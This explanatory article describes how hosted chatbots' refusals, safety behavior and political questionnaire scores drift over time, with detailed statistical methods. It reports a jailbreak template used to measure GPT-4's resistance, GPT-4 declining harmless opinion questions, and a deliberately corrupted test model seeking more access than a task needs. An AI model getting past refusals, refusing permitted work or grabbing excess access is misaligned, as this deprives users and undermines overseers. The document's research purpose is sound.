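# How refusals, safety behavior and political leanings of hosted chatbots have changed over time

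## How a hosted chatbot can change, and how a change is measured

A hosted chatbot is a language model that people use through a company's website or its programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model questions and receive answers. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The company runs the model on machines it controls and can change the model at any time, with or without an announcement. Someone who asks the same question in spring and autumn may therefore get a full answer one time and a refusal the other. Drift is the usual word for a change over time in how a chatbot answers the same questions, whatever the cause. Researchers have looked for drift in what chatbots refuse to do, how they handle dangerous or sensitive questions, and where their answers fall on political tests.

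### What a company can alter

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that turn a prompt into an answer. A company first trains a model on a very large body of text, then gives it further training, called post-training, to shape how it answers and what it declines. Further post-training changes the weights. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a fast version of the model behind ChatGPT, in October 2025 with training meant to help it recognize emotional distress and point people to crisis services.

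Other parts can change while the weights stay the same. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. OpenAI revised it in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A router chooses which model answers. OpenAI's router sent conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models until the October 2025 update, when it began sending them to GPT-5 Instant. Content filters are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's answer and can block either. The company also decides how long a reasoning model works on a question before replying. OpenAI shortened that time on 10 January 2026, mistakenly including users who had picked the "Extended" setting, and corrected the error on 4 February.

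Thinking time can affect a model's safety as well as its speed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked whether the model would take more resources or access than a task needed. With reasoning on, the model answered much like a version trained only on sound advice, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan introduced the fault deliberately, so the result shows what could happen and is not evidence that it happened at OpenAI.

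Some changes last only days. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. A tester who ran the same questions once a month could easily have missed that version.

### What an outside tester can see

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from question to answer into layers and examines which of them an outsider can observe or adjust. The table summarizes the parts relevant here.

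| Part | Through the website | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and post-training | A model name in a menu | A more exact model name, but no proof of which weights stand behind it |
| System prompt | Hidden, though unofficial copies circulate | Usually empty unless the tester writes one |
| Content filters | Only their effect on the answer | Sometimes an error code; filters specific to the website are out of reach |
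| Choice of model | May depend on account, subscription or a hidden experiment | The tester names the model; hidden routing remains possible |
| Randomness and thinking time | Company defaults, with a few user controls | Often adjustable |

The last entry is becoming less true. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom randomness setting.

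The website and the API also give different results. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical questions through both to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. They asked each question five times, with memory off and the paired requests seconds apart. Answers through the API were correct 3.4 percentage points more often. The API also did better by about 12 points on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with whoever describes a quarrel, even when the roles are reversed. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers roughly as variable as the website's but barely changed the accuracy gap. The cause is unknown, because Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes led to the same weights. Most of their questions tested knowledge and reasoning, not refusals.

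Still, most published evaluations use the API, because it is fast and cheap, and then report the results as findings about "ChatGPT". *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) criticizes this practice in studies of health advice. Testing the models and the moderation filter separately is a partial remedy. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through OpenAI's models and its moderation filter, and counted a text as blocked on ChatGPT if either one stopped it. This method reconstructs the website's behavior and could be wrong wherever OpenAI combines the models and the filter differently.

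### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the company says it will keep fixed, such as GPT-4 of June 2023. An alias is a name without a date that the company can point at a newer version. For example, the alias chat-latest stands for the model currently in ChatGPT. In *Chat Latest*, OpenAI promises to update the version behind the alias regularly. It launched the alias on 28 May 2026 and updated the version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. In June the alias stood for the latest "Instant" model, but by August it stood for the latest model available to paying Plus and Pro subscribers.

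A model name without a date is not always an alias. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has issued undated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, that are snapshots. A snapshot fixes only the weights, so everything else in the table can still change. Anthropic promises fixed weights under each such name in *Model IDs and versioning*, but warns that changes to the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic can still produce minor differences in behavior. OpenAI likewise repaired a fault in image processing in September 2026 without renaming the two models it affected.

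### Three ways to compare

Asking the same alias the same questions on different dates comes closest to observing change as it happens. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from mid-August on SpiralBench, a benchmark of long conversations with a simulated user who becomes increasingly deluded. In August, harmful behavior, such as flattery or feeding the delusion, outweighed helpful behavior, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. Results for the alias of the older GPT-4o hardly changed on the same prompts, so a fault in the test is unlikely to explain the difference.

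This design cannot show what caused a change. OpenAI's retraining for distress, which began to reach users on 3 October, could explain it, but Kirgis and colleagues could not tell new weights from a new filter or instruction. Nobody can question the August version now, either.

Comparing two dated snapshots of a model gives more control. While both versions remain available, a tester can question each of them several times and add questions later, and others can repeat the work. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such a comparison can show that the versions differ, but not which day the difference reached users of the website or what in the newer version caused it.

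Snapshots also expire. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, and the shutdown date for the June version is 23 October 2026. The best-known comparison in this field can therefore no longer be repeated through the ordinary API. OpenAI usually gives at least six months' notice for general models, three months for chat variants and as little as two weeks for previews.

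A third design compares a model with its successor, as Dai and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. This is the comparison that matters to a customer who has to upgrade, and it can test a company's claims about a new release. But everything about the two models may differ at once, and researchers may have to measure them differently. GPT-5 returned some refusals as error codes, while GPT-4.1 refused only in words, so Dai and colleagues needed separate detection rules for the two.

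As a shortcut, researchers often test old and new releases in the same month and plot the scores by release date. The resulting chart compares releases but doesn't track how a chatbot changed over time. The company may have altered the filters around the old model since launch, the API version may never have been used on the website, and the chart omits any updates between releases.

### What counts as a refusal

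A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request. An evasive answer neither declines nor does what the user asked. The response rate is the share of questions that the model answers directly, so it falls when either refusals or evasive answers become more common. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Some prompts are written to draw out harmful answers, and the attack success rate is the share of them that succeed. This rate means little on its own, because a chatbot that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the best possible score, zero.

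Researchers using these definitions can classify the same reply differently. Suppose someone has lost the key to a filing cabinet and asks how to open it. The chatbot answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't explain lock picking. The maker can cut you a new key from the number on the lock." A researcher who searches for apologetic phrases records a refusal, and so does one who applies "all or part" strictly. A third researcher uses a judge model, a language model that classifies other models' answers, to sort replies into complete, evasive and refused. The judge could reasonably pick "complete", since the owner now has a way into the cabinet, and that would raise the response rate instead of lowering it.

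The result also depends on which list the question comes from. If it comes from a list of harmless requests, the first two researchers count the reply as an over-refusal and the third does not. If it comes from a list of prompts about burglary, a grader counts the same reply as a failed attack, or as a successful one if the grader thinks the tip about key numbers would help a thief.

Researchers face the same choices in real studies. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia and drew up a list of refusal phrases for each model after reading its first batch of replies. "I'm sorry, but" is on the list for GPT-4.1 but not the one for GPT-5. They left out of the count any reply that failed to repeat the text but didn't admit the failure. Of the 166 refusals in GPT-4.1's first run, 103 gave the passage's length as the reason, which may have nothing to do with its subject.

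Chen and colleagues labeled the answers to their sensitive questions by hand, which avoids the problems with phrase matching but limits the number of questions (they used 100). Judge models can label far more answers, but they make mistakes. Kaplan argues that these mistakes largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, as long as the judge stays the same and can detect at least part of the change. Replacing the judge, as the speech-tracking project SpeechMap did, makes this cancellation unreliable unless the new judge also rescores the old answers.

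### Telling change from noise

A model can give different answers to the same question even if it hasn't changed. It builds a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece at random, weighted by probability. Lowering a setting called temperature makes it choose the most likely piece more often. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, close to the minimum of zero, and some answers still changed when they repeated the questions.

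Repeat disagreement is how often one version contradicts itself in this way. If D is the share of questions on which two versions disagree, and R₁ and R₂ are their repeat disagreements, then

excess disagreement = D − (R₁ + R₂) / 2

For GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions in March and June 2023, D was 27% and the repeat disagreements were 2.8% and 7.0%. Subtracting the average of the two repeat disagreements from D leaves an excess of 22.1 percentage points. Subtracting the larger one instead gives a more cautious estimate of 20 points.

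Averaging the two versions' repeat disagreement makes the excess disagreement zero only when both versions give every answer with the same probability. If one version gives answer k with probability pₖ and the other with probability qₖ, two draws from the first version disagree with probability 1 − Σpₖ², and a draw from each disagree with probability 1 − Σpₖqₖ. Subtracting the average repeat disagreement from the disagreement between versions leaves ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)². Because the differences are squared, the measure detects reversals of firm answers well but changes in mild leanings poorly. A model that goes from saying yes half the time to saying yes 70% of the time has an excess disagreement of 4 points.

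For refusal rates and other percentages the standard tool is the test for a difference between two proportions:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the fraction for both sets combined. If nothing had changed, z would fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty. If a chatbot refuses 20 of 100 questions in May and 10 of 100 in June, z is 1.98, just above the 1.96 threshold.

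That formula assumes two separate sets of questions. When the questions are identical, the paired version (McNemar's test) uses more of the information. It ignores every question with the same outcome both times and counts only the switches:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of questions refused only in May and c the number refused only in June. If 12 refusals disappeared and 2 new ones appeared, z is 2.67. If the June refusals all fell on new questions, so that 20 disappeared and 10 appeared, z is 1.83 and the change no longer passes, although the two percentages are the same as before. With so few switches an exact binomial calculation is safer than z; it gives a probability of about 1.3% for the first case and 10% for the second.

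Both tests treat each question as a separate piece of evidence. Six paraphrases of one question are not six separate pieces, so Kaplan calculates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping all wordings of each question together.

A study that reports no change should also report the smallest change it could have detected. Kaplan sets this at 2.8 standard errors, a change that a test would detect four times out of five. In experiments on two small open models, the smallest shift that a set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many requests. A study that gives a chatbot a few dozen prompts and finds its refusals unchanged may therefore have missed a shift of ten points or more.

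## GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023

In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT ran on two models, GPT-3.5 and the newer, stronger GPT-4. OpenAI announced new snapshots of both on 13 June. On 27 June it pointed the aliases gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 at them, so software that used those names switched models automatically. The June text of OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes the new snapshots as easier to steer and able to hand tasks to outside programs, but does not mention refusals.

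Chen and colleagues compared the March and June snapshots of both models on tasks including mathematics, programming and a medical exam. Two of the tests measured whether the models would answer at all, and GPT-4's behavior changed considerably on both.

### Sensitive questions

For one test, the researchers wrote 100 questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly. They sent these through the API with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, then labeled each reply by hand as a direct answer or not. They also sent each question inside a jailbreak template, a ready-made text meant to get a chatbot to stop refusing. They used the template with the most user votes on a website that collected such texts. The other test used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a dataset drawn from public opinion polls, with the added instruction "Pick the best single option".

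| Response rate | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions in a jailbreak template | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| 1,506 opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% | Nearly all | Nearly all (up 2 points) |

On the plain sensitive questions, GPT-4's rate fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. Only GPT-4's change is statistically significant at the 5% level. A two-proportion test gives a z of about 3.4 for GPT-4 and about 1.95 for GPT-3.5, just short of the 1.96 threshold. An exact test gives about a 10% probability that a gap as large as GPT-3.5's would arise by chance.

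Both versions got the same 100 questions, so the paired test suits the data better, and anyone can run it on the replies that Chen and colleagues published. It could change the conclusion for GPT-3.5. If the June version still answered both of the questions that the March version had answered, six questions switched, all toward answering, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it instead declined those two and answered eight others, ten questions switched, eight toward answering and two toward declining, and the probability is about 11%. The published percentages fit both cases. The overlap hardly matters for GPT-4, because z is between 3.1 and 4.0 in every case. Unlike the totals, though, the paired data would also show which subjects GPT-4 had stopped answering questions about.

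The jailbreak results show a similar contrast. The share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 78% to 31%, far too large a drop to be chance. There is no good evidence that GPT-3.5 became harder to trick. Its share fell from 100% to 96% because the June version declined four questions that the March version had answered. Under the exact paired test, four changes would all go the same way by chance 12.5% of the time. The drop looks significant only under the ordinary formula (z = 2.02), which ignores the pairing.

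Even for GPT-4, a single jailbreak template is a narrow test. If OpenAI had trained the June version on examples of the best-known jailbreak, the response rate would have fallen without the model becoming more resistant to others. The June rate of 31% was also still six times the rate for the same questions asked without the jailbreak.

A chatbot should decline all 100 questions, so a lower response rate counts as an improvement here. Because Chen and colleagues included no harmless questions that resembled the sensitive ones, their test can't show whether GPT-4 had become better at recognizing harmful requests or more reluctant in general. They also grouped refusals and evasive answers under one label and did not report how well labelers agreed.

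In March both models tended to explain a refusal in a paragraph, but by June they gave a single line such as "Sorry, but I cannot assist with that". GPT-4's average reply to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. Most of that drop must have come from shorter refusals, because GPT-4 directly answered only 16 fewer questions in 100. For the lost answers to account for the whole drop, each would have to have been nearly 3,000 characters longer than a refusal. People whose requests GPT-4 declined in June therefore learned less about what was wrong with their requests, which the response rate doesn't measure.

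### Opinion questions

GPT-4's response rate on the opinion questions fell from 97.6% (about 1,470 answers) in March to 22.1% (about 330) in June. These were ordinary, harmless poll questions. When asked about the future importance of the United States in the world, the March version chose the option that the country would become less important. The June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

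A chatbot's score on such questions can change simply because it leaves many unanswered, which matters to anyone using them to measure its politics. The June result also shows that GPT-4's new reluctance extended well beyond harmful requests. Still, declining to choose an opinion is different from refusing a harmless request for help, and some users may prefer a chatbot that doesn't take sides. The result is over-refusal only if one thinks a model should pick a survey option when told to.

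GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months, but 27% of its answers changed. Repeated runs disagreed on only 2.8% and 7.0% of answers, too few to explain the change. About 300 changed answers remain after allowing for that noise. The response rate alone would not have revealed this change.

Chen and colleagues do not say which way those opinions moved, so the changes could have pushed GPT-3.5 toward one political side or canceled out. They also do not report how often GPT-4 gave different answers when asked the same question again, but noise could not plausibly explain a drop of 75 points.

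### A stronger safety layer, or weaker instruction following?

Chen and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI gave GPT-4 "a stronger safety layer" in June, while GPT-3.5 became less conservative. This fits GPT-4's results on sensitive questions well, since it gave fewer direct answers, with and without the jailbreak template, and its refusals became more uniform. Retraining the model could have produced the same figures, as could adding a separate filter, which the word "layer" suggests.

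A filter against dangerous content explains the results on the opinion questions less well, because there is no obvious reason it would block an answer about America's place in the world. If a single change caused both results, it must have been broader than such a filter, and may have included training that made GPT-4 less likely to give opinions.

Their other explanation is that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, a common cause of many of the changes, including those in mathematics. To test this, they wrote a separate set of simple instructions. One asked GPT-4 to answer a question about a scientific paper's abstract with yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. Another told it not to use "sorry" or "as an AI model" when replying to the sensitive questions, and compliance fell from 74% to 19%.

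These large drops are weaker evidence of a decline in instruction following than they look. In June, GPT-4 did put its yes or no in brackets, but it failed because it capitalized the first letter. The test that banned the word "sorry" measures refusal style as much as instruction following. If OpenAI had trained the model to decline with a stock apology, the same drop would appear even if the model followed every other instruction as well as before.

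Other results in the same study are evidence against a general decline. On three simple formatting instructions, such as adding a comma to each word, GPT-4's compliance changed by only −2, +4 and −1 percentage points. But it got worse at combining them, with compliance falling by 24 points when it had to add the commas and remove quotation marks at once. In a task that required it to search Wikipedia through another program, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. Chen and colleagues attributed part of this rise to the March version's failure to keep to the format that the program required. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change in following instructions, although more than a quarter of its opinions changed.

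It is also somewhat circular to say that GPT-4 stopped answering because it followed instructions less well. A chatbot that is told to pick an option and declines has, by definition, failed to follow an instruction, so this explanation restates the result and leaves its cause open. Safety training or filtering is therefore the better explanation for the sensitive questions. For the opinion questions, neither explanation has much direct support.

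### What OpenAI had said about GPT-4's refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released in March, describes how the company trained the model to decline some requests and answer others. A classifier built from GPT-4 used a written set of rules to label each practice reply as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling, for example), disallowed content, or a safe answer. Training rewarded refusals on harmful prompts and answers on prompts known to be safe. An early version of GPT-4 had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one listed some options along with a health warning.

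By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also followed company policy 29% more often when responding to sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm.

In Chen and colleagues' March data, by contrast, GPT-4 directly answered 21 of the sensitive questions and GPT-3.5 answered only two (z of about 4.2). Both results could be correct, because OpenAI used its own prompts and judged replies against its own policies, while Chen and colleagues counted direct answers to questions they chose. The versions of GPT-3.5 may also have differed. With the jailbreak template, GPT-4 did answer less often than GPT-3.5 in March, 78% against 100%. But the conflicting results on plain questions are a reason not to treat OpenAI's 82% figure as a general fact about the two models. That figure also compares one model with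 another, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 itself changed after release.

The training method may explain why refusals became shorter. OpenAI could reward a particular style of refusal, so it could shorten refusals by changing the rules that define that style. The report's example of an improved refusal, to a question about making a bomb, is three sentences long. OpenAI did not announce any later decision to prefer one-line refusals.

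### Did GPT-4 get worse?

Most of the public argument in July 2023 was about ability. Users had complained for weeks that GPT-4 was declining. On 13 July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's vice president for product, Peter Welinder, replied on Twitter, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He hypothesized that people who use a chatbot more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper came out days later, and Futurism's *Model Behavior* called it a compelling data point against that hypothesis. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, was more careful, telling Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

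OpenAI responded on 20 July by adding a note to its June announcement. It wrote that most of its measurements had improved but performance on some tasks might have worsened, so it let customers keep using a fixed snapshot. OpenAI listed "refusal behavior", along with instruction following and factual accuracy, among the things it was trying to improve in new versions, but it gave no figures and did not say whether it wanted more refusals or fewer. It kept the March snapshots available until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

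The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the study in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities mainly from its first, very expensive round of training, which companies do not repeat. Later training is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. A hosted chatbot's behavior is therefore likely to change a good deal while its capabilities stay about the same. They thought all of the study's findings fitted this pattern.

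Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the mathematics test, which asked whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper every number was prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this evidence, GPT-4's default guess had changed but its mathematical skill had not declined. The change looked like a collapse in skill because the original test used only primes.

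Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A score of 84% on an even mix means that the March version identified at least 68% of the composites, so it wasn't just guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with small factors, which are easier to identify. But the revised paper also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the March and June versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%. Most of the original drop occurred because the June version tended to answer immediately instead of following that instruction.

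The programming result has a similar explanation. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The formatting could still have broken a customer's software, even though the code had improved.

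None of this undermines the refusal results. A tester can observe directly whether a model declines a question, but has to infer from its answers whether it can recognize a prime, and that inference can be wrong. GPT-4 could presumably still have picked an option in a survey in June, but it usually didn't, and Chen and colleagues were measuring how often it did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the paper's evidence of worse performance was confined to mathematics and code. Their account of cheap, frequent retraining even gives a reason to expect refusals to change.

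Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about sensitivity to the prompt does apply to the opinion survey. In slides for a talk that October, they list it as a hard problem in testing language models, since a result may reflect the wording of a question more than the model. Chen and colleagues used a single format for the survey, and another might have drawn more answers from the June version. The 22.1% is GPT-4's response rate for that format, and its rate in ordinary conversations about politics could have been quite different.

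User votes give some support to the complaints. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from a website that ranks models by user votes, rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. With that gap, the March version would be expected to win about 57% of direct comparisons. GPT-3.5 hardly changed, from 1106 to 1112. LMSYS cautioned that the mix of users might have shifted over the summer, and that the March version of GPT-4 had not faced the models added later. To check, LMSYS brought that version back, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. The ratings don't show why people preferred it. More refusals in the June version could be part of the reason, but so could shorter answers or something else.

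### A daily record of GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues compared two points in time, while *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tracked the alias gpt-3.5-turbo continuously from 5 March 2023. Every day, the researchers sent it the same 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, repeating each question three times to average out randomness. Every month, they also sent it nearly 39,000 questions from standard tests of language understanding, reading and arithmetic.

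From March to September, scores changed by more than a tenth of the previous score in only 10 of 120 month-to-month comparisons. The biggest drop was on one reading comprehension test, from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. Accuracy on school arithmetic was 78.0% in both March and June, then 73.4% in July.

*ChatLog*'s results are compatible with the swings that Chen and colleagues found, because the two projects measured different things. Tu and colleagues did not test GPT-4, which had the large changes in willingness to answer, and they scored answers for quality, not for refusals. Average scores can also stay almost level while many answers change. On the medical exam in Chen and colleagues' study, 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, but its accuracy fell by just 0.8 points because newly correct answers nearly balanced newly wrong ones. *ChatLog* is thus good evidence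 against a general collapse in GPT-3.5's abilities, but it has almost no bearing on whether GPT-4 refused more.

Tu and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions every day, which makes it possible to date the change. For these questions, they calculated what share of the words in ChatGPT's answers also appeared in a reference answer. The score averaged 0.296 from 10 May to 27 June and 0.246 from 28 June to 14 August, and it barely drifted within either period. The drop came one day after OpenAI's announced switch to the June snapshot. This confirms that the change between snapshots reached people who used the alias, and that it arrived all at once.

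An earlier, smaller break occurred on 24 March, when the score rose from 0.282 to 0.297. Tu and colleagues attribute it to a new version of the model, but OpenAI described the June release as the first update to these models, so the March break has no announced cause. OpenAI may have changed something other than the weights or made an update that it didn't count as one, or the researchers' data collection may have changed without their noticing. A comparison of the March and June snapshots could not have detected the March break.

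## Political tests of ChatGPT and the reported shift to the right

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's political leanings by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, a web quiz by the political journalist Wayne Brittenden. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". The respondent can strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two scores, each between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left to right and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian, so two negative scores place the respondent in the libertarian-left quadrant.

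To test a chatbot, a researcher sends it the statements with the four options, collects the replies and scores them as if a person had given them. Chatbots often decline to choose, so most researchers also tell them to pick one option and say nothing else. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models by February 2024. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and ten forced the model to choose.

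### The first tests of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to UnHerd (2022), the researcher David Rozado published the results of several political quizzes he had given ChatGPT on 5 December, and one quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* reports two more rounds of his tests. About two weeks later, three of four tests put ChatGPT closer to the center, and Rozado suspected that OpenAI had adjusted it. After 9 January 2023, he gave it 15 tests, and 14 placed it left of center. He then described the December results as preliminary and based on limited data.

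The scores moved toward neutral and back, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT's political leanings did the same. Rozado used four tests for one comparison and 15 for the next, and later studies with repeated runs found that results can easily differ by a point or more on the compass. Rozado's 2023 paper, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, contains firmer evidence of change. The 9 January version declined some questions in a Pew Research Center quiz that the 15 December version had answered, so Rozado kept the December result for that quiz. ChatGPT had become less willing to answer some political questions within 25 days, and one of the 15 results came from a version no longer in use.

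Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, accounted for randomness in the model's answers by giving it all 62 statements 100 times, in a new order each time. They scored the answers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree" and calculated an average for each statement by bootstrapping. This means drawing 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, returning each to the pool before the next draw, and averaging them. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the spread of the averages shows how much of a result could be luck.

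Motoki and colleagues also wanted a measure of bias that did not depend on the compass's own scoring. They had the model answer as itself, then as an average Democrat and an average Republican, and fitted a straight line across the 62 statements:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × impersonated answer + error

With both sets of answers on a common scale, β₁ is the correlation between the default and impersonated answers. It was 0.96 for the Democrat, −0.12 for the Republican (too small to distinguish from zero) and −0.86 for a "radical Republican". On 62 politically neutral questions, used as a check, the default answers agreed strongly with both impersonations, as expected. Impersonating British and Brazilian voters gave similar results, with correlations of 0.98 for a Labour supporter and 0.97 for a Lula supporter.

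The weakness of this design is that the model generates both the Democrat's and the Republican's answers. When Motoki and colleagues asked it to answer as a member of the military, a group that leans Republican in the United States, its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican. They count this as further evidence of bias, but it could also mean that the model is bad at imitating conservatives. In that case, the gap between its default answers and the ones it gave as a Republican would be a poor measure of how far it is from real Republicans.

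A more basic problem with using the study as an early measure of ChatGPT is that it tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*). When Narayanan and Kapoor put the 62 statements directly to ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, it refused 33 and answered 24 directly. It gave opinions much more often when forced to pick an option.

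Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues (2024), in *The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT*, tested the ChatGPT website, using the version OpenAI labeled "Mar 23". Three of them, on different computers and networks, gave ChatGPT eight tests ten times each and opened a new chat for every run. On one of these, the Political Compass Test, ChatGPT averaged −6.48 on the economic axis (standard deviation 0.95) and −5.99 on the social axis (standard deviation 0.73). All ten runs fell in the libertarian-left quadrant.

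The other seven were quizzes about the national politics of the G7 countries. Converted to the same scale, they averaged −3.27 on the economic axis and +0.58 on the social axis. Changing the questionnaire halved the measured economic lean of the same version of ChatGPT and removed its libertarian lean. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, since a point on one quiz need not equal a point on another. Still, studies of successive versions should compare only scores from the same questionnaire.

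### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same test

Members of the same group then compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024). They ran the Political Compass Test 100 times on the March 2023 snapshot of each model through the API. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis, almost exactly what the website version had scored. GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73.

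The difference is much too consistent to be chance. If one run of each model is picked at random, GPT-4's has a 91% probability of being further right on the economy and a 95% probability of being less libertarian. Weber and colleagues nevertheless call the reduction in bias negligible, because both models remain well inside the same quadrant. With 100 runs per model, even a shift too small to matter to any user can be statistically significant.

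It is also doubtful that GPT-4's opinions were any closer to the center than GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 chose one of the "strongly" options 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%. If a "strongly" answer counts twice as much as a plain one, the average strength of an answer is 1.31 for GPT-3.5 and 1.03 for GPT-4. Shrinking GPT-3.5's scores in that proportion, without changing any answer from agreement to disagreement, gives about −5.2 and −4.8, very close to GPT-4's scores. This is only a rough check because the real test has its own weights for each statement, but GPT-4's less frequent use of "strongly" could account for the whole gap.

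Weber and colleagues also told each model to answer from each of the four quadrants in turn. GPT-4's average scores fell in the assigned quadrant all four times. GPT-3.5's did so only for the libertarian left and the authoritarian right. As an authoritarian right-winger, GPT-4 scored +3.06 and +4.86, so one line of instruction moved its economic score by more than eight points. A company could therefore shift a chatbot's score substantially through the system prompt alone, and a test through the API, which normally omits the company's prompt, would not detect the shift.

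### "Turning right?"

Both of those snapshots date from March 2023, so comparing them shows how two models differed but not whether either changed over time. In early 2025 Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu, of Peking University and Renmin University, published "Turning right?", a study of change between versions, in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. The press covered it widely. They gave the Political Compass Test to older and newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found a statistically significant shift to the right on both economic and social questions, though every version stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant.

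According to Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, Liu and colleagues worked in developer mode and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones. They left the randomness at its default so that the answers would vary as they do for ordinary users, and they sent the prompts from three accounts in case the model's answers differed between users. These are sensible precautions, and using three accounts can rule out a quirk of one account.

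Press accounts disagree on how much data there was. Hedrih gives 3,000 responses per model, while Desmarais, in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, says the researchers repeated the questions over 3,000 times with each model. If a response is an answer to one statement, 3,000 responses make about 48 complete tests. If it is a whole test, they contain 186,000 answers. The difference hardly matters for the significance of the result. Given the spread that Weber and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5's economic score, the average would have a standard error of about 0.11 points over 48 tests and about 0.01 over 3,000. Either is small enough to make a half-point shift look certain.

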